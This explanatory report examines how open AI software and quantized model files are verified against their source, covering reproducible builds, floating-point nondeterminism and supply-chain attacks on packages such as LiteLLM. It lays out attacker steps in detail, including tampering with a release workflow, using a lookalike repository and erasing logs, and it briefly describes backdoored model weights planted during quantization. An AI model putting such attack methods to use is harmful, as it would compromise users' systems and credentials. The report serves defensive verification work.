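# Checking that the AI software and model files people run match their published source

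## What people run when they run open AI software

Open AI software is software whose developers publish at least part of what it is made from. This is source code for an ordinary program, and usually the weights for a language model, which are the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download such software and run it at home, and many people do. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) cites an internet-wide scan that found more than 320,000 publicly reachable, self-hosted language-model services, 155,423 of them running Ollama.

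Almost everyone who runs open AI software runs files that somebody else made, or claims to have made, from the published material. Correspondence means that a released file came from its stated source and from nothing else. Engineers have worked for more than a decade on ways to check this for ordinary programs, but the work on model files is much more recent.

### How source becomes a file

Source is the human-readable material used to make a released file. For a program, it includes the code and the build instructions. A processor cannot run most source code directly, so a compiler translates it into machine instructions (native code), and a linker joins the translated pieces to libraries of ready-made routines. This whole process is called a build, and the compiler, linker and libraries together are called the toolchain. The build produces an artifact, which is the program, package or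 model file that people download.

Python is the main language of AI software. An interpreter runs the text the programmer wrote, so a user can open an installed Python file and read it. But Python is slow at arithmetic, so AI packages do the heavy calculation in native code, where a reader sees only machine instructions.

Users get artifacts from package registries, which are public stores such as the Python Package Index (PyPI) for Python or Hugging Face for models. People tell artifacts apart by their hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes, and in practice two different files never have the same one. A signature is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a certain key or account approved a file. Hashes and signatures both apply to the finished file, and don't show how it was made unless someone adds that information.

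### One home computer, piece by piece

Suppose a user with a Linux machine and an NVIDIA graphics card (a GPU, the processor that does most of a model's arithmetic) wants to chat with an open model and try a few experiments in Python. Setting this up puts six kinds of files on the disk.

| What arrives | Is its source public? | Who built this copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Inference program, which loads the model and produces its answers | Yes | The project, a Linux distribution or a volunteer |
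| Python packages | Mostly | The maintainers, often with parts that others compiled |
| GPU driver, the part inside the operating system's core | Yes | NVIDIA |
| GPU libraries and firmware | No | NVIDIA |
| Compressed model file | The original weights usually, the training data rarely | Registry staff or a volunteer |
| Tokenizer and chat template | Readable inside the model file | The model's developer, then whoever converted the file |

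To run an open model, people first install an inference program. Ollama's installation page, *Linux*, gives a single command that downloads a script from Ollama's website and immediately runs it, as well as manual instructions for unpacking a ready-made archive. Ollama relies on llama.cpp, an open-source engine whose README offers both prebuilt programs and instructions for compiling one's own. When the official project has no suitable build, users may download one that a third party compiled from the public code. For example, the README of *llamaup*, a small project, says that llama.cpp's releases include programs for NVIDIA cards on Windows but not on Linux, so llamaup compiles and distributes the Linux versions.

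Python packages mostly arrive as wheels. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Glossary* classes the wheel as a built distribution, whose files an installer only has to move to the right place, whereas a source distribution needs a build step. Pip, the standard installer, uses the wheel whenever one exists. Wheels often contain readable Python, as *Beyond Source* (2026) points out, but they can also contain compiled code without its source. They can also be large; *MiniTensor* (2026) lists a Linux wheel of PyTorch, the most common library for neural networks, at 887.9 megabytes.

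Some of the native code in wheels comes from outside the project. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) found in *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* that only 1,878 of the 100,000 most popular packages bundle other projects' compiled libraries, yet these reach 28% of PyPI through packages that depend on them. One example is igraph, a package for analysing networks. Its build script installs libxml2, a library for reading XML files, from a Red Hat package and copies the compiled file into the wheel, so the wheel that igraph's maintainers publish includes code that Red Hat compiled.

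The graphics card's software is the least open part of the system. NVIDIA publishes the source of its kernel modules, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system's core, and its installer now chooses this open version by default. The modules still arrive already compiled, and the components outside the core are identical whichever version the user picks. Those components include CUDA, the platform AI programs use to run on the card. When NVIDIA opened the kernel modules in 2022, it stated that this layer would stay closed. NVIDIA's *End User License Agreement* for CUDA forbids reverse engineering, though it lets developers ship compiled copies of the CUDA runtime and the matrix library cuBLAS with their applications. According to Hackaday's *NVIDIA Releases Drivers With Openness Flavor* (2022), many functions that AMD and Intel implement in the Linux kernel are, on NVIDIA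 cards, in a binary file that runs on a small processor within the GPU, so opening the kernel modules did not expose them.

People also run a model, whose developers typically release its weights at 16 bits each. At that precision, a model with eight billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes, too much for most home graphics cards. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision. At 4 bits each, the same model needs about 4 gigabytes plus some overhead. The common method splits the weights into small blocks, gives each block a scale, and stores each weight as a small whole number. The program multiplies that number by the scale to recover the approximate weight. With a scale of 0.02, a weight of 0.137 is stored as 7 and recovered as 0.14. People usually store the quantized model in GGUF, which the GGML project's specification describes as a single-file format to which people convert models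 developed in PyTorch or another framework.

The person who converts a model into a file for others to run is seldom the model's developer. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, which came from 61 publishers. For 148 of the repositories, an outsider could still obtain the higher-precision weights and any calibration data used in the conversion. None recorded the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used to produce the file.

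The GGUF file includes two small items, a tokenizer and a chat template. The tokenizer cuts text into tokens, the numbered word fragments that a model takes as input. The chat template arranges the user's message, earlier turns and hidden instructions into the format the model saw in training. The template is itself a program, which NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF* describes as a script in the templating language Jinja2. It can affect the output in ways users do not expect. For example, the template of Meta's Llama 3.2 normally inserts the current date into the prompt. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) traced the large differences they first saw between graphics cards to the date changing in tests that ran past midnight.

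### Degrees of openness

"Open" can describe several kinds of model release. The developer of an open-weight model lets people download the weights and the code needed to run them, but keeps the training data and usually the training code private. Most popular open models, including the Llama and Qwen families, are open-weight. A few developers release much more. The Allen Institute for AI also published the training data, the training code and snapshots of the weights saved during training for its OLMo models, and EleutherAI did the same for Pythia. Other developers fall in between, for example by describing their training data in a paper without releasing it.

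An open-weight release lets people run, test and modify a model, but it doesn't let them confirm how the weights were produced. It also leaves the word "source" ambiguous, since the source could be the full-precision weights that someone quantizes or the data and training code behind those weights. People dispute which of these should be called the source.

### From openness to transparency

The usual argument for open software is that people can check what it does because the code is public. This argument needs four premises.

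1. The developers have published everything that determines the software's behaviour.
2. Competent people have inspected it.
3. The file that runs came from that published material and from nothing else.
4. The tools that made the file preserved its meaning.

If all four hold, the public can know what the software does. That conclusion no longer follows if any one fails, which can happen in ordinary cases without an attacker.

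Cooper and colleagues ran seven matrix multiplications through NVIDIA's cuBLAS library on three models of graphics card, with identical inputs. None of the seven gave the same bits on all three cards. The library chooses among many routines by undocumented rules, and the routines add numbers in different orders. The results differed by at most about five millionths of the output's scale, but someone with all the published code and the exact weights still cannot work out which result a given card will produce.

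Inspection, the second premise, often comes late. In 2024 the maintainers of llama.cpp discovered that many existing GGUF files lacked an entry naming the rule for splitting text before tokenization, although the conversion code had been public all along. For those files the program uses a default rule, which the maintainers say is wrong "in almost all cases". Two years later Patodiya still found 26 such files among 305 in the official Ollama library. Fourteen of them work anyway. The other twelve, all versions of one small coding model, do badly on programming tasks, but Patodiya does not settle whether the missing entry is the cause.

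This premise is harder to meet for a neural network, because nobody can read eight billion weights the way they read code. Inspectors mostly try inputs and watch the outputs. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, so inspectors won't see it unless they happen to try that trigger.

The igraph wheel illustrates the third premise. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that it bundles a copy of libxml2 with a known vulnerability, CVE-2025-6021, that is fixed in patched copies. A reviewer could read the patched source and still miss the vulnerability in the file that igraph users run. Attackers have also exploited this gap between reviewed source and distributed files. Recompiling the source does not easily close it. *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich, 2026) reports that two automated tools reproduced published Python wheels byte for byte in only 15.4% and 19.1% of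 their rebuilds, though the mismatches often had harmless causes.

As for the fourth premise, a compiler may change a program in ways its author did not intend. A standard example is a program that overwrites a password in memory after using it. If nothing reads that memory again, an optimizing compiler may remove the overwrite as unnecessary. The artifact then leaves the password in memory, even though the source erases it.

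Quantization can lose far more. Patodiya took five files from the Ollama library that solved none of 164 programming tasks and rebuilt each from the original weights. Every tensor (an array of model weights) in the five files matched the rebuilds exactly, so the files failed even though nobody had corrupted or altered them. Four were low-precision versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, whose 4-bit version solves about 80% of the same tasks. When Patodiya repeated the conversion with calibration data, which the quantizer uses to find where rounding errors matter most, three of the four solved between 46% and 69% of the tasks.

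### Three questions about a download

People who ask whether a download is genuine may be asking whether it is the file the publisher released, whether it was made from the stated source, or whether that source is safe. These questions can have different answers, as four cases of a quantized model show.

| Case | The publisher's file? | From the stated source? | Is the source safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
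| A download site swaps in another file | No | No | Yes |
| The converter plants a backdoor while quantizing, then signs the result | Yes | No | Yes |
| The converter faithfully quantizes weights that already carry an attack | Yes | Yes | No |
| The converter faithfully quantizes sound weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Checking a file against a hash from a trusted place, or checking its signature, can reveal that the file was swapped, but it can't catch a dishonest converter, whose signature is valid. Liu and Tsai argue that having converters sign their files would prove who each file came from without tying it to the developer's weights. Even if the developer also signed those weights, the two signatures cover different files.

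Somebody has to repeat the conversion and compare the results to expose the dishonest converter. The Reproducible Builds project promotes this approach for ordinary programs. Developers make the build always give the same output and record the build tools or specify them in advance, so that users can rebuild the program and check that it matches. Repeating the conversion doesn't help when the original weights already carry an attack, because an honest quantization of them reproduces perfectly. Only examining the weights, or how their developer trained them, could reveal the attack, and that protects users only if the file they run came from the examined weights.

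### Rounding and the order of addition

Rebuilding from source and comparing the results works only if the same source gives the same bytes each time. Computer arithmetic can make the bytes differ even without tampering.

Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and a separate exponent for the size. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains the effect with a decimal version that keeps three digits. In that system 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250, because the exact answer, 1253.4, needs five. Now add 1230, 4 and 4, rounding to three digits after every step:

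- (1230 + 4) + 4 = 1230 + 4 = 1230, since 1234 rounds down to 1230 both times.
- 1230 + (4 + 4) = 1230 + 8 = 1240, since 1238 rounds up.

In floating-point arithmetic, (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c), because the computer rounds after each addition. Two small numbers can be lost to rounding if each is added separately to a much larger one, but still change the result if they are added together first.

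The order of addition also changes results in the formats that models use. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, a 16-bit format common for model weights, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time gives 1, because each is less than half the gap. In 32-bit arithmetic, the two orders compared in the paper gave identical results for these numbers, but order still changed the result for another set.

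A language model adds up thousands of products for each number it computes, and a GPU splits that work among many small processors. If the split stays the same, so does the answer. For example, Thinking Machines repeated one large multiplication a thousand times on one card and got the same bits every time. A different card, a new library version or a different number of requests in the batch can change the split and the order of addition, which can change the answer. Engineers therefore distinguish a computation that repeats exactly on one machine from a bitwise reproducible one, which gives identical bits on different hardware.

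The discrepancy usually stays in the last digits, but it becomes visible when a model is nearly undecided between two next tokens. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, a model set to always pick the likeliest next token gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the two answers diverged from there. Across twelve combinations of card type, card count and batch size, the accuracy of one 7-billion-weight reasoning model on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points in BF16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

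Rounding can affect how a model file is made as well as how it runs. A quantizer calculates each block's scale in floating point, and some compilers fuse a multiplication and an addition into one step that rounds once instead of twice. Liu and Tsai confirmed that turning this fusion on or off can by itself change the stored bytes of a quantized model. Someone who rebuilds a file from the right weights and recipe may therefore get a different hash, and nobody can tell from the mismatch alone whether the cause was rounding or tampering.

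## Attacks on AI packages and where in the release process they struck

In 2026 attackers got malicious code into releases of LiteLLM (in March and again in October), Mistral's Python package (in May) and Microsoft's Agent Framework (in November). Such a release looks like an ordinary download, with the right name and a plausible version number. Whether any check could have warned users depends on where in the release process the attackers added the code.

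### Four points of attack

Developers keep the source of an open project in a public repository, usually on GitHub, a site that stores code and records each change as a "commit". Many projects build the artifact with a workflow, a script that runs on GitHub's machines. The project then publishes the artifact on a registry, where users download it.

Suppose a package adds numbers, and an attacker wants it to steal passwords too. The attacker can strike at four points.

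- In a source attack, the password-stealing code goes into the public repository. The attacker may have stolen a developer's account, or may be one of the developers. The artifact matches its source, and both are malicious.
- In a build attack, the official repository stays clean, but the attacker changes what the build reads or does. The project's own systems then produce a malicious file.
- In a publication attack, the attacker skips the project's build, makes a file elsewhere and uploads it to the registry under the project's name, usually with a stolen credential.
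- In a download attack, the project's real file stays intact, and the attacker gets users to fetch a different one, for example a file with the same name on another registry.

Four checks can help detect these attacks. Rebuilding from the public source can expose anything added later in the release process. A signature check exposes a file that was not signed with the project's key. A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which source, build service and instructions produced a file, and checking it can expose a file that the project's build service did not make. Only source review, which means reading the code, can find malicious code in the source itself.

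### How an attacker released LiteLLM 1.107.0

LiteLLM lets a program call more than a hundred language-model services through one interface. Many teams run it as a gateway, a server that stores their keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers and makes the calls for them. Anyone who breaks into that server gets all the keys.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) is the project's own account of the October attack, written with its security director, Oliver Jensen. It begins on May 27, when a configuration file containing a master key went into a public LiteLLM repository. The key gave access to the project's Agent Platform, an experimental system that let AI agents propose code changes on GitHub. The team quickly noticed, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key.

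On October 10 an attacker used that key to enter the Agent Platform and found a GitHub token, a string that software presents in place of a password. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization and had unrestricted permissions, so it gave the attacker control of every LiteLLM repository. It also bypassed the extra login step that GitHub normally requires before sensitive changes. That evening the attacker ran workflows on throwaway branches to steal two engineers' tokens, then deleted the records of both runs within minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

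The attacker next targeted the repository that controls LiteLLM's releases. Wang reports that the attacker first proposed a change there but could not get it approved, because few people had the right to approve changes. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the protections and push the change anyway. The Hacker News places this between 10:08 and 11:08 UTC on October 21. From then on, the release workflow took its source from Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real repository, BerriAI/litellm, which has no hyphen in its name.

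The release still needed one account to start it and another to approve it. Normally, an engineer starts it and a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office approves it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to get bug fixes out faster, so any engineer could approve a release that another had started. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Wang points out that the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway, and believes the attacker used separate identities to leave fewer suspicious log entries.

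| Time on October 21 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:39 | LiteLLM 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Container images, which bundle LiteLLM with everything it needs to run, follow |
| 11:53 | The attacker starts deleting the records of the release runs |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM becomes aware of the malicious releases |
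| 13:23 | PyPI freezes the release |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing the container images |

The release was therefore on PyPI for about an hour and three quarters. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads in that time, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). That count includes copies fetched by mirror sites and by the caches of automated build systems, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the incident, so the number of infected computers is probably lower. No organization had publicly confirmed a breach when Martin wrote, but the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload.

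The LiteLLM malware ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even if that program did not use LiteLLM. It used Python's startup hooks, which are files that Python processes each time it starts (analysed for Microsoft by Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026, in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*). Running pip, the tool normally used to remove the package, therefore also triggered the malware.

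### Whether the malicious code was in the public source

The malicious code was not in LiteLLM's official repository. In *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, an analysis for the security company SafeDep, Singh (2026) compared the release with the repository and found no public commit containing the code. According to Park, LiteLLM also said in its first report that the source tagged as version 1.107.0 is clean and that the released files came from the attacker's repository.

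Singh's comparison also shows that the release's source archive held little evidence of the attack. LiteLLM uses a build tool called maturin, and the attacker had added one line to its settings, telling it to copy a folder named "cook" into the wheel. The source archive, which PyPI hosted alongside the wheels, contained that line but not the folder, while each of the seven wheels contained three extra files.

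*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a guide from the software organization Mozilla.ai, recommends this second method of unzipping the wheel and comparing it with the tagged source. It is much easier than an exact rebuild, and it would have worked here because the malware sat in separate Python files. It would not work if an attacker hid the code inside a compiled library, which has no source text to compare.

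Even in this favourable case, the comparison was untidy. The tag for 1.107.0 pointed to a commit whose settings listed the version as 1.108.0. The released source archive matched a later commit, apart from five edited files and the setting's missing folder. Four of the five edits were harmless one-line additions, which Singh also found in the legitimate release 1.106.2. An automatic comparison would therefore have flagged legitimate LiteLLM releases too, and people soon ignore such warnings.

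The October attack was a build attack by the definition above. The build correctly compiled the source it was given, and the wheels presumably correspond to the attacker's repository, but correspondence is judged against the stated source. Users had every reason to think that this was BerriAI/litellm, and a rebuild from that repository would not have produced the three files.

### Whether the release carried valid provenance

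The malicious LiteLLM 1.107.0 release was properly signed. LiteLLM states that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" it, and Cornelißen (2026, *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*) concludes that this is why the signature and origin looked correct. The attacker did not have to steal the signing key because the project's systems applied it on request. Comparing the file's hash with the one on PyPI would not have revealed the attack either, because PyPI lists the hash of whatever file it receives.

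A valid signature and a plausible origin are weaker evidence than a provenance attestation, and the published accounts do not show that version 1.107.0 had an attestation. After the March attack, LiteLLM listed build provenance as something it still planned to add. By October, according to Park, it had adopted Trusted Publishing. Under this arrangement, PyPI accepts uploads from one named workflow instead of from anyone who holds a password or long-lived token, and the malicious release came from that workflow.

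An attestation probably would not have exposed the attack. GitHub workflows usually produce attestations that name the repository in which the workflow ran, which here was LiteLLM's genuine release repository. The workflow fetched the lookalike while it was running. To expose the attack, the attestation would also have had to list the fetched source, and the user, or a program acting for the user, would have had to know that the hyphen was wrong.

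Trusted Publishing is worth adopting because it removes a long-lived upload token that someone could steal, but uploads are then only as safe as the accounts that control the workflow. In the October attack, the attacker used stolen developer accounts to change the trusted workflow, start it and approve its output. The attack is a counterexample to the Mozilla.ai guide, which argues that nobody can publish a malicious version of its own package with a compromised developer account because the package reaches PyPI only through an automated workflow.

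The March attack on LiteLLM shows the kind of attack Trusted Publishing can prevent. PyPI (2026) traces it to an API token exposed through a compromised dependency, the security scanner Trivy. Attackers used the token to publish malicious releases of LiteLLM and another package, telnyx. The attack took place at the publication stage, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* reports that no malicious code had reached the repository's main branch. Both projects then adopted Trusted Publishing, and LiteLLM also moved its releases to a separate repository and began signing its container images. These measures closed the route used in March. Seven months later, the attacker struck one stage earlier, at the build, and the new defences certified the compromised build as legitimate.

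LiteLLM has since changed its signing again, and from November 15 it signs releases without a stored key. This protects against key theft, but the October attacker got a signature without stealing the key.

### Other packages, other points

Two malicious releases of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a package for building AI agents, followed in November 2026. Knowing that a release was malicious is not enough to tell where in the release process the attack struck. If the code entered through the public repository, a rebuild would have matched the release, and only a reviewer could have found the code. If it entered during the build or upload, a rebuild from the official source would have exposed it. The same two possibilities apply to version 2.4.6 of Mistral's package, which LiteLLM's security blog describes as part of a campaign that hit more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python ones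 in May.

The December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, which publishes the popular object-recognition software YOLO, struck first at the build and then at the upload to PyPI. The attacker proposed a change to the project from a branch whose name contained shell commands, and one of the project's workflows ran them. This let the attacker tamper with the release build, apparently through cached files that the build reused. Versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 contained a cryptocurrency miner that was not in the repository, yet they had valid attestations because the project's real workflow had produced them. A few days later the attacker uploaded 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 directly, using an old PyPI token that the project had not revoked. These two versions had no attestations, so a user who required them would have rejected this pair but still accepted the first.

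The torchtriton attack of December 2022 struck at the download step. Nightly test versions of PyTorch depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own server. Someone registered the same name on PyPI and uploaded a malicious package there. For five days around the end of that month, pip checked both places and installed the malicious copy, which collected SSH keys and other private files once a program loaded it. PyTorch's source, build and published file were all sound. Anyone who rebuilt torchtriton from source and compared the result with the file on PyTorch's server would have correctly reported a match, while users were installing a different file. Rebuilding protects users only if they compare the rebuilt file's hash with that of the file on their own disk. They would also need to check that any signature came from PyTorch, since the attacker could have signed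 the malicious package.

The XZ Utils attack is the hardest to classify. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, including many that run AI software. Over about two years, someone using the name Jia Tan won the maintainer's trust and became a co-maintainer. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 with a backdoor that let the holder of a secret key run commands on certain Linux servers through their remote-login service. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than they should.

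The XZ backdoor had two parts. The compiled payload was openly available in the repository, disguised as damaged files for testing the decompressor. The build script that unpacked the payload and put it into the library was only in the release archive, the packaged copy of the source that Linux distributions download and compile. Only a build from the archive therefore produced a backdoored library, and anyone who repeated that build from the same archive would have got the same backdoor and reported that the builds matched. These archives normally contain generated build scripts that the repository lacks, so one more difference attracted no attention. Harmless differences between the repository and the release could have hidden the attack on LiteLLM in the same way.

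The attack on node-ipc, a JavaScript package that helps programs exchange messages, was entirely in the source code. In March 2022 the package's maintainer added code that overwrote files on computers that appeared to be in Russia or Belarus. He committed it to the public repository and released it through the normal release process.

### Which check would have caught each attack

No check that compares a package with its source would have caught node-ipc, because the two matched. A rebuild would also have passed XZ if the rebuilder had accepted the release archive as the source, and it would pass Agent Framework if the malicious code entered through Microsoft's repository. The other attacks all left a difference between the file that users installed and the official source. That difference was partly the attackers' choice. From October 10, the LiteLLM attacker could have used the owner's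 token to commit the malware to the public repository. More people might have noticed it there, but every rebuild would have matched.

The table applies only if someone runs the check before installing. For LiteLLM 1.107.0, there were less than two hours to do so before PyPI froze the file, which Upwind reported after 27 minutes. Cornelißen's advice to wait a few days before installing new releases would have kept users safe without their having to rebuild anything themselves, although it relies on someone else inspecting them in the meantime.

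| Case | Point of attack | Did artifact and official source differ? | Would have caught it | Would have missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Publication | Yes | Rebuild; provenance, if users had required it | Source review |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Build | Yes | Rebuild, or comparing the wheel's files with the repository | Signature; source review; probably provenance |
| Agent Framework, November 2026 | Source, build or publication | Only if the code entered after the source | Source review if it was in the source, otherwise a rebuild | Rebuild if it was in the source, otherwise source review |
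| Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, 2024 | Build | Yes | Rebuild | Provenance; source review |
| Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, 2024 | Publication | Yes | Rebuild; provenance, by its absence | Source review |
| torchtriton, 2022 | Download | Yes | PyTorch's signature or provenance, if required; comparing the installed file with a rebuild | Source review; a rebuild compared only with PyTorch's own copy |
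| XZ, 2024 | Source and publication | Yes, between repository and release archive | Rebuild from the repository; review of the archive's build scripts | Signature; rebuild from the archive |
| node-ipc, 2022 | Source | No | Source review | Rebuild; signature; provenance |

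## Reproducible builds: rebuilding a program and comparing the bytes

Anyone who had rebuilt LiteLLM 1.107.0 from its official repository would have got a file without the malware. That file would have differed from the published one, but many rebuilds differ even when nobody has tampered with the program. For example, two people who compile the same program on different days can get different files because the compiler writes the date into each one. Developers make a build reproducible by removing or recording whatever causes these differences, so that any remaining difference is evidence that the published file doesn't match its source.

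### What counts as a reproducible build

According to Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, environment and instructions can make bit-for-bit identical copies of the artifacts. The source is a particular revision of the code, or a source archive. The environment includes the versions of the compiler and libraries, the build settings, and details such as the locale (the computer's language and regional conventions) if they affect the result. The publisher states which of these must be the same and which output files should be identical, normally the program or package but not the build log. People check that the files are identical by comparing their hashes.

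A build is reproducible only if anyone can get the same bytes. A developer who builds twice on one laptop and gets the same bytes has shown only that the build is repeatable on that laptop. A colleague with another user name and other folders may get different bytes. Engineers call software rebuildable if its build finishes without errors, which is a weaker property still.

A program that could once be reproduced exactly may not stay reproducible as it ages. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (Nanni, Malka and colleagues, 2026) reports an attempt to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid, an app store for open-source Android software, had once reproduced exactly. The build finished for 83% of them, and 94% of those were still identical, so about 78% of the original set still reproduced. Most of the failed builds needed a package that was no longer available.

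A signature verifies who built a file, but checking that the file matches its source requires a rebuild (Malka and Engelen, 2026, *Lila*). A file can pass the signature check and fail the rebuild check, as LiteLLM 1.107.0 would have.

A project can also call its build reproducible even if nobody has checked the latest release. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) glossary, *Reproducible Build*, therefore has a separate term, "verified reproducible build", for a result that somebody independent has confirmed. To check a release, that person must first find out how the publisher built it. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) calls an artifact verifiable only if an outsider can recover enough about its source and environment from the published file alone to rebuild it.

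### Why honest builds differ

In *Reproducible Builds*, Lamb and Zacchiroli divide the causes of differences between builds of the same source into two groups. Some builds pick up information from their environment that is unrelated to the source, such as the time or a folder name. Others involve randomness, so their output can vary even when the environment stays the same.

| Cause | How it gets into the file | Remedy |
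|---|---|---|
| Date and time | The program displays when someone built it, or an archive stores a time for each file | Use a date that belongs to the source |
| Build folder | Error messages include a full path such as /home/alice/project | Tell the compiler to shorten the path |
| File order | The system lists a folder's files in no fixed order, and the linker joins them in that order | Sort the list |
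| User name | An archive stores the owner of each file | Set a fixed owner |
| Locale | Sorting rules and date formats follow the user's language | Set a fixed locale |
| Compiler version | A newer compiler may choose different machine instructions | Record the version and install the same one |
| Randomness | The build writes out an unordered table, or parallel tasks finish in a different order | Fix the random seed, or sort the results |
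| Leftover memory | Unused gaps in a file keep whatever was in memory before | Fill the gaps with zeros |

Timestamps are by far the most common cause of differences between builds. The usual remedy is SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, an environment variable (a named setting that programs can read) that holds a date as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. Build tools that support it use this date instead of the current time. The Linux distribution Debian sets it to the date of the latest entry in the package's changelog, and a project that uses Git can use the date of its last commit.

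Some toolmakers have objected that this makes their software report a false time. Reproducible Builds' *SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH* replies that users could always set their computer's clock to any time. Setting the clock would not be enough to make builds identical, however, because a long build reaches its last step at a slightly different second each time. Dropping the real build date loses little information, since people can build old software at any time, so the date does not tell them which version they have.

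The compiler's version needs different treatment, because every build needs some compiler. One solution is to fix the whole environment in advance. Early on, Bitcoin and the Tor Browser ran every build inside a standard, sealed-off system. Lamb and Zacchiroli point out that this slows builds and restricts which tools developers can use, and that most such systems do nothing about randomness. Nix, a package manager, makes the fixed environment part of each package. Its build recipes specify the exact software each build needs, and a hash identifies each recipe.

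Debian instead records the environment at the time of the build. Each build produces a .buildinfo file, which lists the exact source version, the version of every package the build used and the hashes of the results. For example, the file for one version of black, a Python code formatter, lists the compiler GCC 10.2.0 and Python 3.8.2, among many other packages. An independent party, called a rebuilder, installs those versions, repeats the build and compares the hashes of its results with those in the file.

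When the hashes differ, engineers use diffoscope, a program that the Reproducible Builds project wrote to compare builds. It unpacks nested archives and converts compiled files into a readable form, then shows where the two versions differ. In an example from Lamb and Zacchiroli, two builds of a documentation package contained a file with the same entries in a different order. This suggested that a sorting step was missing, possibly from a build tool that many other packages also use.

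Debian's developers also look for these problems before anyone reports them. Their stress test builds each package twice and changes more than 30 conditions between the builds. The second build runs with the clock 18 months ahead, a different language and computer name, and a file system that lists files in reverse order. Anything in the package that depends on these conditions then differs between the two builds.

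### A worked example

Suppose Alice publishes a zip archive containing a short program and its licence. She makes it with a packing script on December 1, 2026. To check the archive, Bob runs the same script on the same source on December 3. The table shows what happens as they repair the script, using invented four-character hashes.

| Change to the script | Alice's hash | Bob's hash | Differences diffoscope finds |
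|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7c1e | b042 | File times and file order |
| Take file times from SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH | 51d8 | e6a3 | File order |
| Sort the file names before packing | 51d8 | 51d8 | None |

A zip archive stores a time for each file, and the original script took these times from the clock. The last change to the source was at midnight UTC on November 20, so Alice and Bob both set SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH to 1795132800 and have the script read it instead. Their hashes still differ, and they can't tell from the hashes that their archives are now more alike, because any difference in a file changes its hash completely. Diffoscope shows that Alice's computer packed the licence first and Bob's packed the program first. Once the script sorts the names alphabetically, both computers pack the licence first, so Alice's hash stays the same and Bob's changes to match it.

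Alice has to publish the new archive, because the one she released on December 1 still has the hash 7c1e. After that, anyone who runs the script and gets 51d8 has confirmed her release. Python wheels are also zip archives, so two wheels can have different hashes even if their Python code is identical.

### What a match proves

If an attacker has altered a published program, an honest rebuilder who starts from the clean source with clean tools will get a different file. If every rebuilder reports a match, the attacker must have corrupted all of them, so that each one either produces the altered bytes or falsely reports their hash.

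Say there are three rebuilders, and an attacker has a 5% chance of controlling each one. If these chances are independent, the probability that the attacker controls all three is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125,

or 1 in 8,000. With a single rebuilder it would be 1 in 20. These are the odds that the rebuilders would all vouch for an altered file. The odds that a file they vouch for is altered are much lower, because most files are honest to begin with. If attackers altered one release in a thousand and every honest release reproduced, only about one matching release in eight million would be bad.

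If all three rebuilders must agree, an attacker who controls any one of them can make a good release look bad. The chance of controlling at least one is about 14%. A user could accept two matches out of three instead, but then an attacker needs only two rebuilders to pass off a bad release, and the chance of controlling two is about 1 in 138. Lamb and Zacchiroli describe a looser scheme for a large community of builders, in which the hash to trust may be the one that at least half of them report.

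All of these figures depend on independence. Suppose the three rebuilders download the same compiler from the same server, and there is a 1% chance that someone has altered that compiler so that it inserts malicious code. The probability that all three confirm a bad file is now

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125 ≈ 0.0101,

or about 1 in 99. Nearly all of it comes from the compiler, so ten rebuilders would be hardly any safer than three.

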